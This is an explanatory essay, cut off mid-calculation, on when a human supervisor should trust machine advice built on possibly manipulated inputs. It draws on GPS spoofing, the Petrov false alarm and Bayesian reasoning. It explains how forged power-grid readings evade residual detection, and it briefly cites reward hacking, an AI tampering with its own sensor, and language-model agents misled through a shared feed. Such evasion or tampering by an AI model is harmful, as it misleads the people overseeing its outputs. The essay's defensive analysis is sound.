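# When a human supervisor should act on AI advice computed from inputs that may have been manipulated

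## What exactly does the supervisor have to decide?

Computers increasingly recommend actions to people who cannot inspect the data behind the recommendation. The supervisor is the person with the authority to follow the recommended action, override it or delay. The machine is an optimiser, which compares options and recommends the one that scores best on its data. If those data are stale, forged or from a faulty sensor, the best-scoring option may be a bad one, and the recommendation will look no different. Deciding how to respond when the data may be unreliable is a problem in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, and airline crews face it in practice.

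In March 2024, Captain Dan Carey of American Airlines was flying a Boeing 777 over Pakistan at 32,000 feet when a "pull up!" alert sounded in the cockpit. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Wall Street Journal, September 2024) describes the incident. The cause was GPS spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite-navigation signals that make a receiver compute a false position, altitude or time. Carey recognised the alert as false. "It was concerning, but it wasn't startling, because we were at cruise altitude," he said. The plane was higher than the summit of Mount Everest, which is at 29,032 feet. *Terrain Ahead, Pull Up!* (RNT Foundation, 2023) had made the same comparison about a similar alert at 37,000 feet near Jeddah.

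The world here is the aircraft's true position above the ground, and the inputs are the GPS receiver's readings and a stored map of terrain. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers and engineers, explains that the warning system overlays the aircraft's computed position on the map and sounds an alert when ground or an obstacle falls inside an envelope ahead of the aircraft. The system can take its horizontal position from another instrument, but it relies on GPS for altitude, so a false altitude can make it place a cruising aircraft among mountains. The system is a very simple optimiser that chooses among a few commands. "Pull up" is the recommendation, Carey is the supervisor, and the action is whatever the aircraft then does.

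Twelve years earlier, another captain had also concluded that his terrain warning came from bad data. On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight was circling at about 6,000 feet near Mount Salak in Indonesia. According to the National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the system sounded "terrain ahead, pull up" once and "avoid terrain" six times, starting 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed the database was faulty and switched the system off. The warnings were correct, and all 45 people on board died. Carey had a fact that settled whether his warning was real, but the charts on the Sukhoi showed no terrain for the area.

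### Four ways for an input to go wrong

An input is corrupted when it no longer reflects the world. It may be out of date or faulty, an outsider may have falsified it, or the system itself may have tampered with it. What the supervisor can infer depends on which of these happened.

The mildest problem is age, where a value was right when an instrument recorded it but is now out of date. Similarly, an inertial unit, which works out position by adding up the aircraft's own movements, becomes less accurate the longer it runs without a correction. A supervisor who knows the time of the last good measurement, and roughly how fast things change, can work out how large the error could be. This requires a working clock, but spoofing also resets aircraft clocks, and OPSGROUP describes how ground systems can then reject current messages as too old.

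A fault is an error that nobody chose for its effect, such as a broken sensor, a software bug or a wrong entry in a database. The supervisor can therefore rely on failure records, and can treat disagreement between two differently built instruments as a useful sign, since they will seldom fail in the same direction at once. However, an optimiser may favour actions that exploit its own faults. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor that scores its work. The sensor then gives the maximum reading, so the robot scores highest by standing in the shower.

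Someone who falsifies an input usually picks a value that will look plausible. Plausibility is therefore decent evidence against a fault but much weaker evidence against falsification. OPSGROUP warns that a GPS receiver can look normal to the crew after spoofing and still hold false data. The forger's intended target also matters. Militaries spoof GPS mostly to ward off drones and missiles. OPSGROUP found no direct attack on a civilian aircraft, and *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, also treats airlines as bystanders. This probably helped Carey, because an attacker who wanted his aircraft to climb would hardly have chosen a moment when the alert was absurd.

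The fourth source is the system itself. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally distinguishes an inner signal, which gives the true value of a situation, from the observed signal, which is the inner signal after a "self-delusion function" has acted on it. If the system has altered its sensor so that it always reports 1, the observed signal is 1 whatever the true value, so a perfect score from that sensor carries no information. Unlike with a worn-out sensor, a supervisor who suspects tampering has to ask whether the system's own actions could have altered the sensor.

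Everitt and colleagues represent sensor errors, software bugs and hijacked sensors with one formula, in which the observed value is a corruption function applied to the true value. This is convenient for proving theorems, but a supervisor has reason to distinguish these causes, because evidence that rules out one may not rule out another. For example, a second GPS receiver guards against a fault in the first but not against a spoofer, who deceives both.

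### False data or bad aims

The terrain computer in Carey's cockpit worked properly and would have stayed silent if it had been given the true altitude. A system with bad aims, by contrast, may have perfectly accurate inputs but maximises a score other than the one the supervisor cares about. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, describes how an AI can be corrupted at each of four steps: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Spoofed sensors belong to the first step and misaligned objectives to the third. Schneier and Raghavan point out that an AI can interpret its inputs accurately and still be fully corrupt.

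Manipulated inputs and a wrong aim can be impossible to tell apart from the AI's recommendations alone. Suppose a hospital system recommends sending a patient home. A falsified laboratory result could produce that recommendation, and so could a scoring rule that puts free beds ahead of recovery. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. An agent's policy, meaning a complete account of what it does in each situation, cannot be uniquely split into an aim and a method of pursuing that aim. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because it cannot distinguish the true split from others that would lead to large losses. The paper is about inferring human preferences from behaviour, but a supervisor who sees only recommendations has the same problem.

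A supervisor who can test the system, as well as watch it, has a better chance of telling why its advice is bad. Running it on a case with known inputs rules out false data, so a bad recommendation points to the method or the aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly suggests that when an AI system's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the system has asserted. Neither test is much use when the supervisor has only 38 seconds to avoid a mountain.

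For a single decision, it may not matter whether the threat is false data or an AI with bad aims, because the supervisor needs to know the chance and size of the harm from following the advice, whatever the cause. The distinction matters a great deal for what comes next. Correcting the data fixes a sound system but makes a system with bad aims more effective at pursuing them. False data also affect only the advice that depends on them. GPS spoofing, for example, leaves an aircraft's other advice intact, while a bad aim may affect every recommendation. An adviser with bad aims may also choose its reports based on how the supervisor will respond, which makes the problem a strategic game.

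### Four choices

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, observe that an attack which fools the model is only halfway successful, because a person still decides what happens. Researchers have largely ignored this second half. Of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks, the three found nine that dealt meaningfully with the human side. The person in question has four options:

- Follow the recommendation as given.
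- Override it and take another action. Often this is the fallback, meaning what the supervisor would have done if no recommendation had come.
- Pay for a check, or wait for more evidence. The price may be money, attention or time.
- Follow in part. A crew that disregards look-ahead terrain alerts after spoofing, yet still obeys the basic ground-proximity alerts that work from a radio altimeter, accepts only the advice that the false signal could not reach. Taking a small, reversible step in the recommended direction is another version.

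Doing nothing is not a fifth option, because an aircraft whose crew does nothing continues on its course. At Mount Salak, the captain who refused to act on the warnings was in effect choosing to fly level towards a ridge. A simulation cited by the National Transportation Safety Committee suggested that the crew could have avoided the mountain up to 24 seconds after the first warning. Waiting any longer to check the warning would have had the same result as overriding it.

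Climbing at every alert as a precaution also carries risks. Industry officials told Tong and Churchill that some pilots have pulled up needlessly. OPSGROUP published figures from one air traffic control centre that logged 2,021 reports of GPS interference over seven months, including 36 terrain-warning activations and 8 uncoordinated climbs. An unannounced climb can take an aircraft into the path of another, and a steep climb at low speed can end in a stall. Repeated false alerts also lower crews' trust in the warning system, which slows their response to true alerts. The absence of an alert does not prove that an aircraft is clear of terrain, either. NASA's *B777 Alerting Issues* lists both a false terrain warning and the loss of a true one among the problems that can accompany degraded GPS.

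### Weighing the alert

Two tools turn these considerations into a decision. Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability when evidence arrives. Take how likely each state of the world was beforehand, multiply it by how likely the evidence would be in that state, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a terrain alert:

P(terrain | alert) = P(alert | terrain) × P(terrain) / P(alert)

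The vertical bar means "given". The expected value of an action is the sum of its payoffs in each state of the world, each weighted by the probability of that state.

In an invented example, a million flights descend in cloud through a region with heavy spoofing. High ground lies ahead of 10,000 of them, and the alert sounds on 9,000 of those. The other 990,000 flights have no high ground ahead, but false data set off the alert on 99,000 of them. Only 9,000 of the 108,000 alerts are therefore correct, or one in twelve. An alert raises the probability of high ground ahead from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent, but it is still probably false.

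Now suppose that a needless climb does 1 unit of harm, a collision does 1,000, and a prompt climb always clears the ground. The expected harm is about 1 unit from climbing and one-twelfth of 1,000, or about 83, from staying level. The crew should climb, even though eleven out of twelve such alerts are false. A supervisor who overrides advice merely because it is probably wrong ignores the stakes, and in this example doing so greatly increases the expected harm.

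Carey's position was different at the first step. At 32,000 feet over Pakistan, no flight has ground ahead of it, and no alert can raise a probability of zero. His check took no time or effort, but it works only at high altitude. An airline manager told the newspaper Dawn that false data can stay in the navigation system and set off alerts hours later, as the flight nears its destination, where mountains are a real possibility.

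### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if it relies on evidence about the world that the cause of the corruption could not also have altered. If the crew in the example looks at a second display that uses the same GPS altitude, it will match the alert on all 108,000 flights, and the probability of terrain will stay at one in twelve. If they instead ask a controller with a working radar, who is wrong once in a thousand cases, the controller will report clear ground on 98,901 of the false alerts and 9 of the true ones. When the controller reports clear ground, the probability of terrain falls to about one in 11,000, the expected loss from staying level drops to roughly 0.09, and overriding the alert becomes the better choice.

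It can be hard to tell from the cockpit whether a piece of evidence is independent. The table sorts several kinds of evidence by what OPSGROUP reports about them.

| Evidence | Does GPS spoofing reach it? |
|---|---|
| Radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground | No |
| Self-contained inertial unit | No, unless the crew set its starting position from a spoofed GPS reading |
| Hybrid inertial unit | Yes, because it uses GPS to update its position, although it also computes a purely inertial one |
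| Ground radio beacons | The signals stay true, but the flight computer may reject a beacon as too far from the false position |
| Position that the aircraft broadcasts to controllers | Yes, it comes entirely from GPS |
| Controllers' radar | No |

An instrument's independence depends on its history as well as its design, as the inertial units show. It also depends on the suspected cause. A radio altimeter is safe from a spoofer but may share a power supply with the system it is supposed to check. Corruption can also block a good check without altering it, as in the case of the beacons.

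A modern emergency beacon transmits its own GPS position, and the satellite rescue service separately calculates the beacon's location from the time and frequency at which its signal arrives. In several cases during 2024, the transmitted position was spoofed, but the rescue service could still recover the true location from its own calculation.

A check must also be running, and must report in time. At Mount Salak the controllers' radar was independent of everything on the aircraft, but its low-altitude alarm did not work for that area, so the lack of an alarm was not evidence that the aircraft was safe. A separate "landing gear not down" alert, which signals that an aircraft is close to the ground with its wheels up, sounded in the cockpit seven seconds before impact. Investigators estimated that the last chance to climb clear had passed 14 seconds before impact.

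## When is the advice worth following if the risk of corruption is known?

The invented terrain example assumed that bad data caused every false alert. Real systems also make mistakes on good data, so a supervisor has to allow for both causes. If the supervisor can estimate the probability of corruption, Bayes' rule and the expected losses determine exactly when to follow an alarm.

### A rule for one alarm

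Suppose a system watches for some rare event, such as a fire or an attack, and recommends action by sounding an alarm. The fallback is to do nothing. Five numbers describe the alarm:

- c is the chance that the data are corrupted.
- h is the hit rate, the chance of an alarm when the data are clean and the event is real.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance of an alarm when the data are clean and there is no event.
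- k1 is the chance of an alarm when the data are corrupted and the event is real.
- k0 is the chance of an alarm when the data are corrupted and there is no event.

When the event is real, an alarm can come about in two ways. Either the data are clean and the system detects the event, which has probability (1−c)h, or the data are corrupted and happen to produce an alarm, which has probability c·k1. The same reasoning applies when there is no event. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

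posterior odds = prior odds × [(1−c)h + c·k1] / [(1−c)f + c·k0]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely an alarm is during a real event than without one. The formula assumes that corruption is equally likely whether or not an event is under way, but an intelligent opponent can make that assumption false.

Take an event that occurs in 1 per cent of cases, with h = 0.95, f = 0.01 and c = 0.05. Corrupted data set off the alarm half the time regardless of what is happening, so k1 and k0 are both 0.5. A million cases then produce these alarms:

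| | Alarms with a real event | Alarms with no event |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 9,025 | 9,405 |
| Corrupted data | 250 | 24,750 |
| Total | 9,275 | 34,155 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.9275/0.0345, or about 27, and the chance of a real event given an alarm is about 21 per cent. If all the data were clean, the chance would be 49 per cent. Only one case in twenty has corrupted data, but those cases produce 58 per cent of the alarms because clean data rarely trigger an alarm.

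Whether to act also depends on the losses from each kind of mistake. Let C be the loss from acting needlessly and L the extra loss from failing to act when the event is real. If p is the chance of a real event given the alarm, ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of p × L and following it has an expected loss of (1−p) × C. Following the alarm is therefore better when L/C is greater than (1−p)/p. In the example, L must be more than about 3.7 times C. With clean data, the figure would be 1.04. A supervisor who wrongly assumes that the data are clean will follow alarms that are not worth following whenever L/C is between 1.04 and about 3.7.

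*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly compares the expected payoff of the AI's recommendation with that of the human's own. It criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. Suppose the loss from a missed event is ten times the loss from a needless action. A supervisor who follows every alarm in the example will act needlessly 79 per cent of the time, which looks like over-reliance under the usual definition, but no other rule based on the alarm alone has a lower expected loss.

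### Why a better AI cannot make up for an insecure input

A perfect system would detect every event in clean data and never raise a false alarm there (h = 1, f = 0), but the 24,750 false alarms from corrupted data would remain. The likelihood ratio would rise from 27 to 39 (0.975/0.025), and the chance of a real event given an alarm would rise from 21 to only 28 per cent. In general, no improvement to the system can raise the likelihood ratio above (1−c+c·k1)/(c·k0).

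Securing the input helps slightly more. Halving the chance of corruption to 2.5 per cent, while keeping the original, imperfect system, raises the likelihood ratio to 42 and the chance of a real event to 30 per cent. Even with a perfect system, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the chance of corruption is below 2 per cent.

Confidence from repeated tests has a similar ceiling in cryptography. Some security systems depend on large prime numbers, and an attacker may supply a number that is not prime. The standard Rabin–Miller test wrongly accepts such a number at most a quarter of the time, so repeating it 64 times should cut the chance of error to 1 in 2^128. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate that a stray memory error could make the testing program accept every non-prime. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10^−13 after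 the program has been in memory for a month, which is more than 2^80 times the intended error rate. Repeating the test more times on the same machine cannot reduce this risk.

Agreement among results can even count against a conclusion. Gunn and colleagues imagine a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is right 70 per cent of the time on ordinary pots, but 1 per cent of pots come from makers who added the element the test detects to their clay. These contaminated pots test positive for Britain 90 per cent of the time, wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive results in a row, then falls towards 50 per cent as more positives follow. A long unanimous run suggests contamination, because a contaminated pot would give ten straight positives about 35 per cent of the time, and an ordinary British pot only about 3 per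 cent.

Gunn and colleagues find the same effect with eyewitnesses. If 1 per cent of police line-ups are biased against the suspect, and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain. A supervisor whose instruments normally differ a little should suspect a common fault when they agree perfectly.

### Petrov and the five missiles

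In the terrain example, the crew should follow an alert that is probably false, because a needless climb does so little harm. The same rule can justify rejecting an alarm that is quite likely to be true when the recommended action is catastrophic and irreversible.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) give a likely explanation in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite, the sun and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like the exhaust of rising missiles.

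The job of Petrov's centre was to validate satellite warnings. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the alarm went up automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov then reported his own assessment to the next command centre. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig's research site, there were at least three layers of assessment and decision above him. Popular accounts exaggerate what he had to decide. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* says he had to choose whether to authorise a retaliatory attack.

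Petrov still had to judge quickly. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalls that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second of delay used up time the leadership needed. He adds that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, drawing on his Washington Post interview, reports that he judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began, largely on a guess.

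He had several pieces of evidence, and they differed a great deal in value:

- His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. This told him little, because a check for broken equipment would not reveal that sunlight was fooling a working sensor.
- The visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, but it bypassed the algorithm that had raised it, so it was a partly independent check.
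- Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive. Five missiles were therefore much more likely under a false alarm than under a real attack.
- He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, despite the tensions of that autumn, and he knew that the new system was prone to false alarms.

Physics Today adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This probably could not have helped Petrov when he made his judgement. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so radar would have detected real missiles about 15 minutes after the satellites did. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radar would have shown nothing at that point whether or not missiles had been launched.

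The four further launches were not four confirmations either. Each was probably another cloud reflecting the same sun.

In a 2015 interview with TIME, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Petrov put the chances that the warning was real at 50-50. He reported it as false because he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. At even odds, an alarm is worth following if missing a real event would do more harm than acting needlessly. Here, the needless action could ultimately have been a nuclear strike. If, for illustration, an unprovoked strike were 1,000 times worse than a delayed response to a real attack, a launch would be justified only if the odds of a real attack exceeded 1,000 to 1. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 39 could justify a launch only if an attack had been about 96 per cent likely before it sounded.

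Delaying a response did less harm than it might have, because the Soviet Union, as Podvig explains, planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The leadership could therefore wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. Waiting left it free to launch or not, whereas a launch could not be undone.

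The leadership could also take an intermediate step by issuing a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, Petrov's alarm could have led to this command. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high. This makes sense under the expected-value rule, because a reversible step needs much less evidence than an irreversible one.

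Reversible steps still carry some risk. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes false warnings in the United States in 1979 and 1980, caused by computer tests and worn-out chips. The warnings led to alert actions by American bomber and missile forces, and Soviet leaders complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of such errors. A rival who sees forces going on alert could mistake a precaution for preparation for an attack.

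It is less clear that Petrov should have let the stakes decide what he reported. The officers above him would weigh the stakes themselves, and for that they needed his honest estimate of the probability of an attack. If he thought the chances were even, reporting a false alarm understated that probability. In his defence, he may have had only two possible answers and very little time, and the 50-50 estimate is a recollection from 32 years later. Podvig thinks the officers would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, although the Russian Nuclear Forces Project concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it.

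### When a check or a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that, in the invented alarm example, a needless action means a loss of 1 unit and a missed event a loss of 10. Acting at once then has an expected loss of 0.79 units, because 79 per cent of alarms are false. A check that was always right would remove that loss, so no check can be worth more than 0.79 units.

Real checks are sometimes wrong, and their value depends heavily on where their data come from. The table compares three checks a supervisor could make after the alarm sounds. The second program is as accurate as the first and errs independently of it on clean data, but corrupted data cause the same errors in both. The separate system is just as accurate and has its own data source, with a separate 5 per cent chance of corruption.

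| Check | Chance of a real event if it confirms the alarm | Chance of a real event if it contradicts the alarm | Most it is worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program, run again on the same data | 21% | It never does | 0 |
| A second program on the same data | 26% | 5% | 0.11 units |
| A separate system with its own data | 88% | 2% | 0.60 units |

The second program helps by catching mistakes that the first made on clean data. However, most of the alarms come from corrupted data, where it repeats the first program's error. Adding more programs on the same data cannot raise the chance of a real event above the 28 per cent that a perfect system would reach.

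Groups of AI systems have this problem too. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested agents that all read the same feed. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when their conclusions were checked by a majority vote or by a judge that could see the original material. Their agreement looked like independent confirmation even though they all relied on the same evidence.

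The Soviet Union seems to have dealt with its satellite problem by adding a different source. Forden and colleagues report that in 1984 it apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. The two views of the American missile fields came from such different angles that sunlight could not dazzle both at once. This protected against reflections, but a software error common to both satellites could still have produced a false alarm.

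Even an independent check is worthless if no result would change the decision. In the example, the chance of a real event is still 2 per cent after the separate system contradicts the alarm. If a missed event is more than 49 times as harmful as a needless action, the supervisor should act whatever the check shows, so there is no reason to run it. If instead a needless action is ten times as harmful as a missed event, the supervisor needs odds of more than 10 to 1 that the event is real before acting. One confirmation from the separate system gives odds of about 7 to 1, so a further independent check is necessary.

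Delay has a different kind of price, which is the chance that help will come too late. Call this chance s, and let m and g be the check's own rates of missed events and false alarms. If the supervisor would otherwise act at once, waiting for the check pays when:

s·p·L + (1−s)·p·m·L + (1−p)·g·C < (1−p)·C

The left side adds up the losses from waiting, which occur if the response comes too late, the check misses a real event, or the check confirms a false alarm. The right side is the expected loss from acting now. If missing an event is a loss of 10 units, waiting for the separate system is better when the chance of being too late is under about 31 per cent. If the loss is 40 units, that chance has to be under 2 per cent.

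High stakes are therefore a reason to wait when most of the danger comes from acting, as it did for the Soviet leadership, and a reason to act at once when most of it comes from delay, as it does for a crew flying towards high ground in cloud.

### When nobody knows the chance of corruption

The main objection to this approach is that supervisors rarely know c. Accidental faults follow some pattern, but a manipulator chooses when to act, so the average rate of corruption may be a poor estimate of the risk when the decision is important.

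Past alarms can help the supervisor decide. When real events are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the overall frequency of alarms is a good estimate of the denominator of the likelihood ratio, (1−c)f + c·k0. The supervisor does not need to know how many false alarms come from corruption and how many from ordinary error. Soviet officers seem to have made a rough judgement of this kind in the mid-1970s. According to Podvig, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake and did not obey.

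A new system has little record to learn from, though. The Soviet satellite system had formally been in service for less than a year when it registered sunlight as missiles.

A supervisor who is unsure of c can use its average value when judging a single alarm, because the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio are both linear in c. If the supervisor thinks c is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent, they should act as if it were 5 per cent. This holds only if corruption is no more likely during a real event than at other times. It also fails for a series of alarms, because each one gives the supervisor new information about c.

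A supervisor who cannot settle on an average can use a range. If c lies somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent, and the other numbers stay the same, the answer is clear in two cases:

- If a missed event costs more than about 12.4 times as much as a needless action, following the alarm pays for every value of c in the range.
- If it costs less than about 1.6 times as much, ignoring the alarm pays for every value in the range.

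Between these figures the right choice depends on c, and the supervisor has good reason to look for an independent check.

The values of k1 and k0 depend partly on what the manipulator wants. Someone who wants to provoke a needless response will make corrupted data always set off the alarm, so both are 1. The chance of a real event given an alarm then falls from 21 to 14 per cent. Someone who wants to hide a real event will make corrupted data never set off the alarm, so both are 0. The chance of a real event given an alarm is then 49 per cent, the same as with clean data, but the chance that an event is under way when no alarm has sounded rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A supervisor who has some idea of what an opponent wants therefore knows whether to be more suspicious of alarms or of silence.

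Corruption is harder to deal with when an opponent chooses its timing. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real event rises to 10 per cent, and an opponent forges alarms on half of all crisis days. A supervisor who keeps using the peacetime numbers will think an alarm is 75 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure is about 18 per cent. The Bayesian solution is to estimate c separately for a crisis, using what the supervisor knows about the opponent's motives and abilities. An airline crew near a war zone has an easier task, because the spoofers there do not time their signals to deceive it.

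This reply is weakest against an opponent who knows the supervisor's rule. The opponent can wait until the supervisor would follow an alarm and then forge one, so the chance of corruption depends on the rule. The supervisor can try to predict how the opponent will respond to the rule, or can stop estimating c and choose a worst-case rule, which guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever form the corruption takes.

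## How do false inputs steer an optimiser, and can the data alone reveal them?

A supervisor who cannot estimate the chance of corruption may try to find the corruption by examining the data. An optimiser makes this harder because it tends to pick options whose scores contain errors in their favour, even when nobody has interfered with the data.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a program scores several options that are all worth zero, and each score contains a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. No single score is biased, but the highest score is too high on average, by 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100. Scoring more options therefore makes the recommended one look better, even though its true value is still zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

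The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then wins on merit more often. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the winning score is still 0.54 too high on average, and the best option wins 73 per cent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. The original paper gave a bias of only 0.22 for a gap of one standard deviation, so the bias shrinks more slowly than it first appeared to.

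The remedy is to shrink each score towards what the supervisor would have expected before seeing it:

adjusted score = prior mean + w × (score − prior mean), where w = V/(V + N)

V is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the options' true values, and N is the variance of the errors. If both are 1 and the prior mean is zero, w is one half. The best of ten scores then averages 2.18, but the option with that score is worth 1.09 on average, so halving the score gives the right estimate.

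Shrinking can also change which option ranks first, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. A score of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks only to 1, so the option with the lower raw score is the better choice.

### Why the correction fails against a forged score

The formula assumes that the errors are random and that their typical size is known, but a forger chooses the error. Suppose a forger enters a score of 3 for one of ten options when it is really worth −5. The formula reduces the score to 1.5, which still beats the usual winner's 1.09. The score of 3 would not stand out either, because about 16 per cent of honest sets of ten contain one at least that high.

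Searching more options also increases the chance that the recommendation rests on false data. If each score has an independent 1 per cent chance of being forged, and forged scores always beat genuine ones, the winning score is forged in about 10 per cent of searches over 10 options and 63 per cent of searches over 100. A supervisor who applies Bayes' rule to a recommendation therefore needs the rate of corruption among winning options, which can be far higher than the rate among all options.

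The supervisor can allow for this by becoming more suspicious as scores rise. In the table, 1 per cent of scores are forged, forged scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 4, and each option with a forged score is worth −5.

| Score | Chance that it is forged | Expected value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 49% | −1.5 |

An option that scores 4 is a worse bet than one picked at random. But this correction depends on a guess about which numbers forgers enter, and a forger who knows the guess can enter a less suspicious number.

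### False readings in an electricity grid

A forger can do this with physical measurements in an electricity grid. Meters report power flows to a control centre, where a computer estimates the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each junction. An economic dispatch program uses that estimate to find the cheapest generation levels that do not overload any line. The supervisor is the control-room operator, who sees the estimate and the recommended levels but cannot see the grid itself.

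In its simplest form, the estimate uses a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the state, and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H gives the readings each state would produce, and it depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings should agree with one another apart from small errors. The computer finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ would produce. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the computer treats some of the readings as bad.

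In an invented example, a substation has two incoming lines, A and B. One meter measures A, another measures B, and a third measures the total. Line A actually carries 60 megawatts and line B carries 80, its safe limit.

If the meter on B falsely reads 50, the three readings are 60, 50 and 140, and the first two do not sum to the third. The best fit is 70, 60 and 130, and the test raises an alarm. But the fit misses every meter by the same 10 megawatts, so the residuals do not show which meter is wrong.

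If the total is also false and reads 110, the readings add up and the residual is zero. Line B now appears to have 30 megawatts to spare. If the cheapest power comes along B, the dispatch program will recommend sending 30 more, and the line will carry 110. The program acts on the false reading because it searches for spare capacity on the cheapest line.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result, which they had first presented in 2009. If the false data added to the readings equal Hc, where c is any change in the state, the residual does not change at all and the estimated state moves by exactly c. The reason is visible in the model:

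z + Hc = H(x + c) + e

The manipulated readings are the same as those that untampered meters, with the same random errors, would give if the state really were x + c. A test that checks only how well the readings fit together therefore cannot detect the manipulation. Detecting it requires further knowledge, such as which states are normal for the time of day.

Liu and colleagues describe practical limits on such an attack. A forger needs to know the current layout of the grid, which changes often and which normally only the control centre knows, and needs access to meters that are often in protected substations. An experienced operator may also notice something odd. False data designed for the linear model, which is an approximation, will not generally escape detection under the more accurate nonlinear model.

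But the nonlinear model has the same weakness. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, trace it to the physics of the grid, because false readings that obey the power-flow equations closely enough will pass any version of the residual test. They also argue that a forger does not need a detailed model of the grid to produce them, which weakens one of Liu and colleagues' reassurances.

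An operator alerted to bad data may still not know what the grid is doing. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), a review, notes that parts of a grid may become unobservable even after detection.

### How well do newer detectors work?

Recent detectors try to use information that a single set of readings lacks. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*.

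One kind of detector monitors the messages that carry the readings. On real control traffic, one such detector caught 87 to 98 per cent of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 11 to 35 per cent of those that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages. It tracked which devices were communicating, how often and with what type of message, none of which shows whether a reported value is true.

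Another detector combined network data with physical measurements to sort half-second windows into normal operation and five types of attack. Hoque and colleagues scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms. It scored 0.96 when they shuffled the windows before splitting them into training and test data, but 0.88 when they trained it on earlier windows and tested it on later ones. The lower figure is the better guide to performance in use, because an operator's detector always classifies data recorded after its training. Deliberate changes to the detector's inputs cut the score to 0.67, and to 0.34 in the harshest test, although Hoque and colleagues say these changes would not be feasible in a real grid.

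They also ran two tests on the sequence of estimated states in simulated grids. A forecast test compares each estimate with a prediction from recent ones. It can miss a falsification that grows slowly, because the forecast adapts to it. A pattern test learns which combinations of values normally occur together as demand varies, and flags states that do not fit, however gradually they develop. The target false-alarm rate for both tests was 5 per cent. On a simulated grid with 118 junctions, the pattern test detected every falsification that grew fast enough. At a slower growth rate, it detected 48 per cent and the forecast test detected 14 per cent.

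An operator can use Bayes' rule to calculate from those rates how likely it is that the inputs were falsified. Suppose the prior probability of such a slow falsification is 1 per cent and the detectors meet their false-alarm target.

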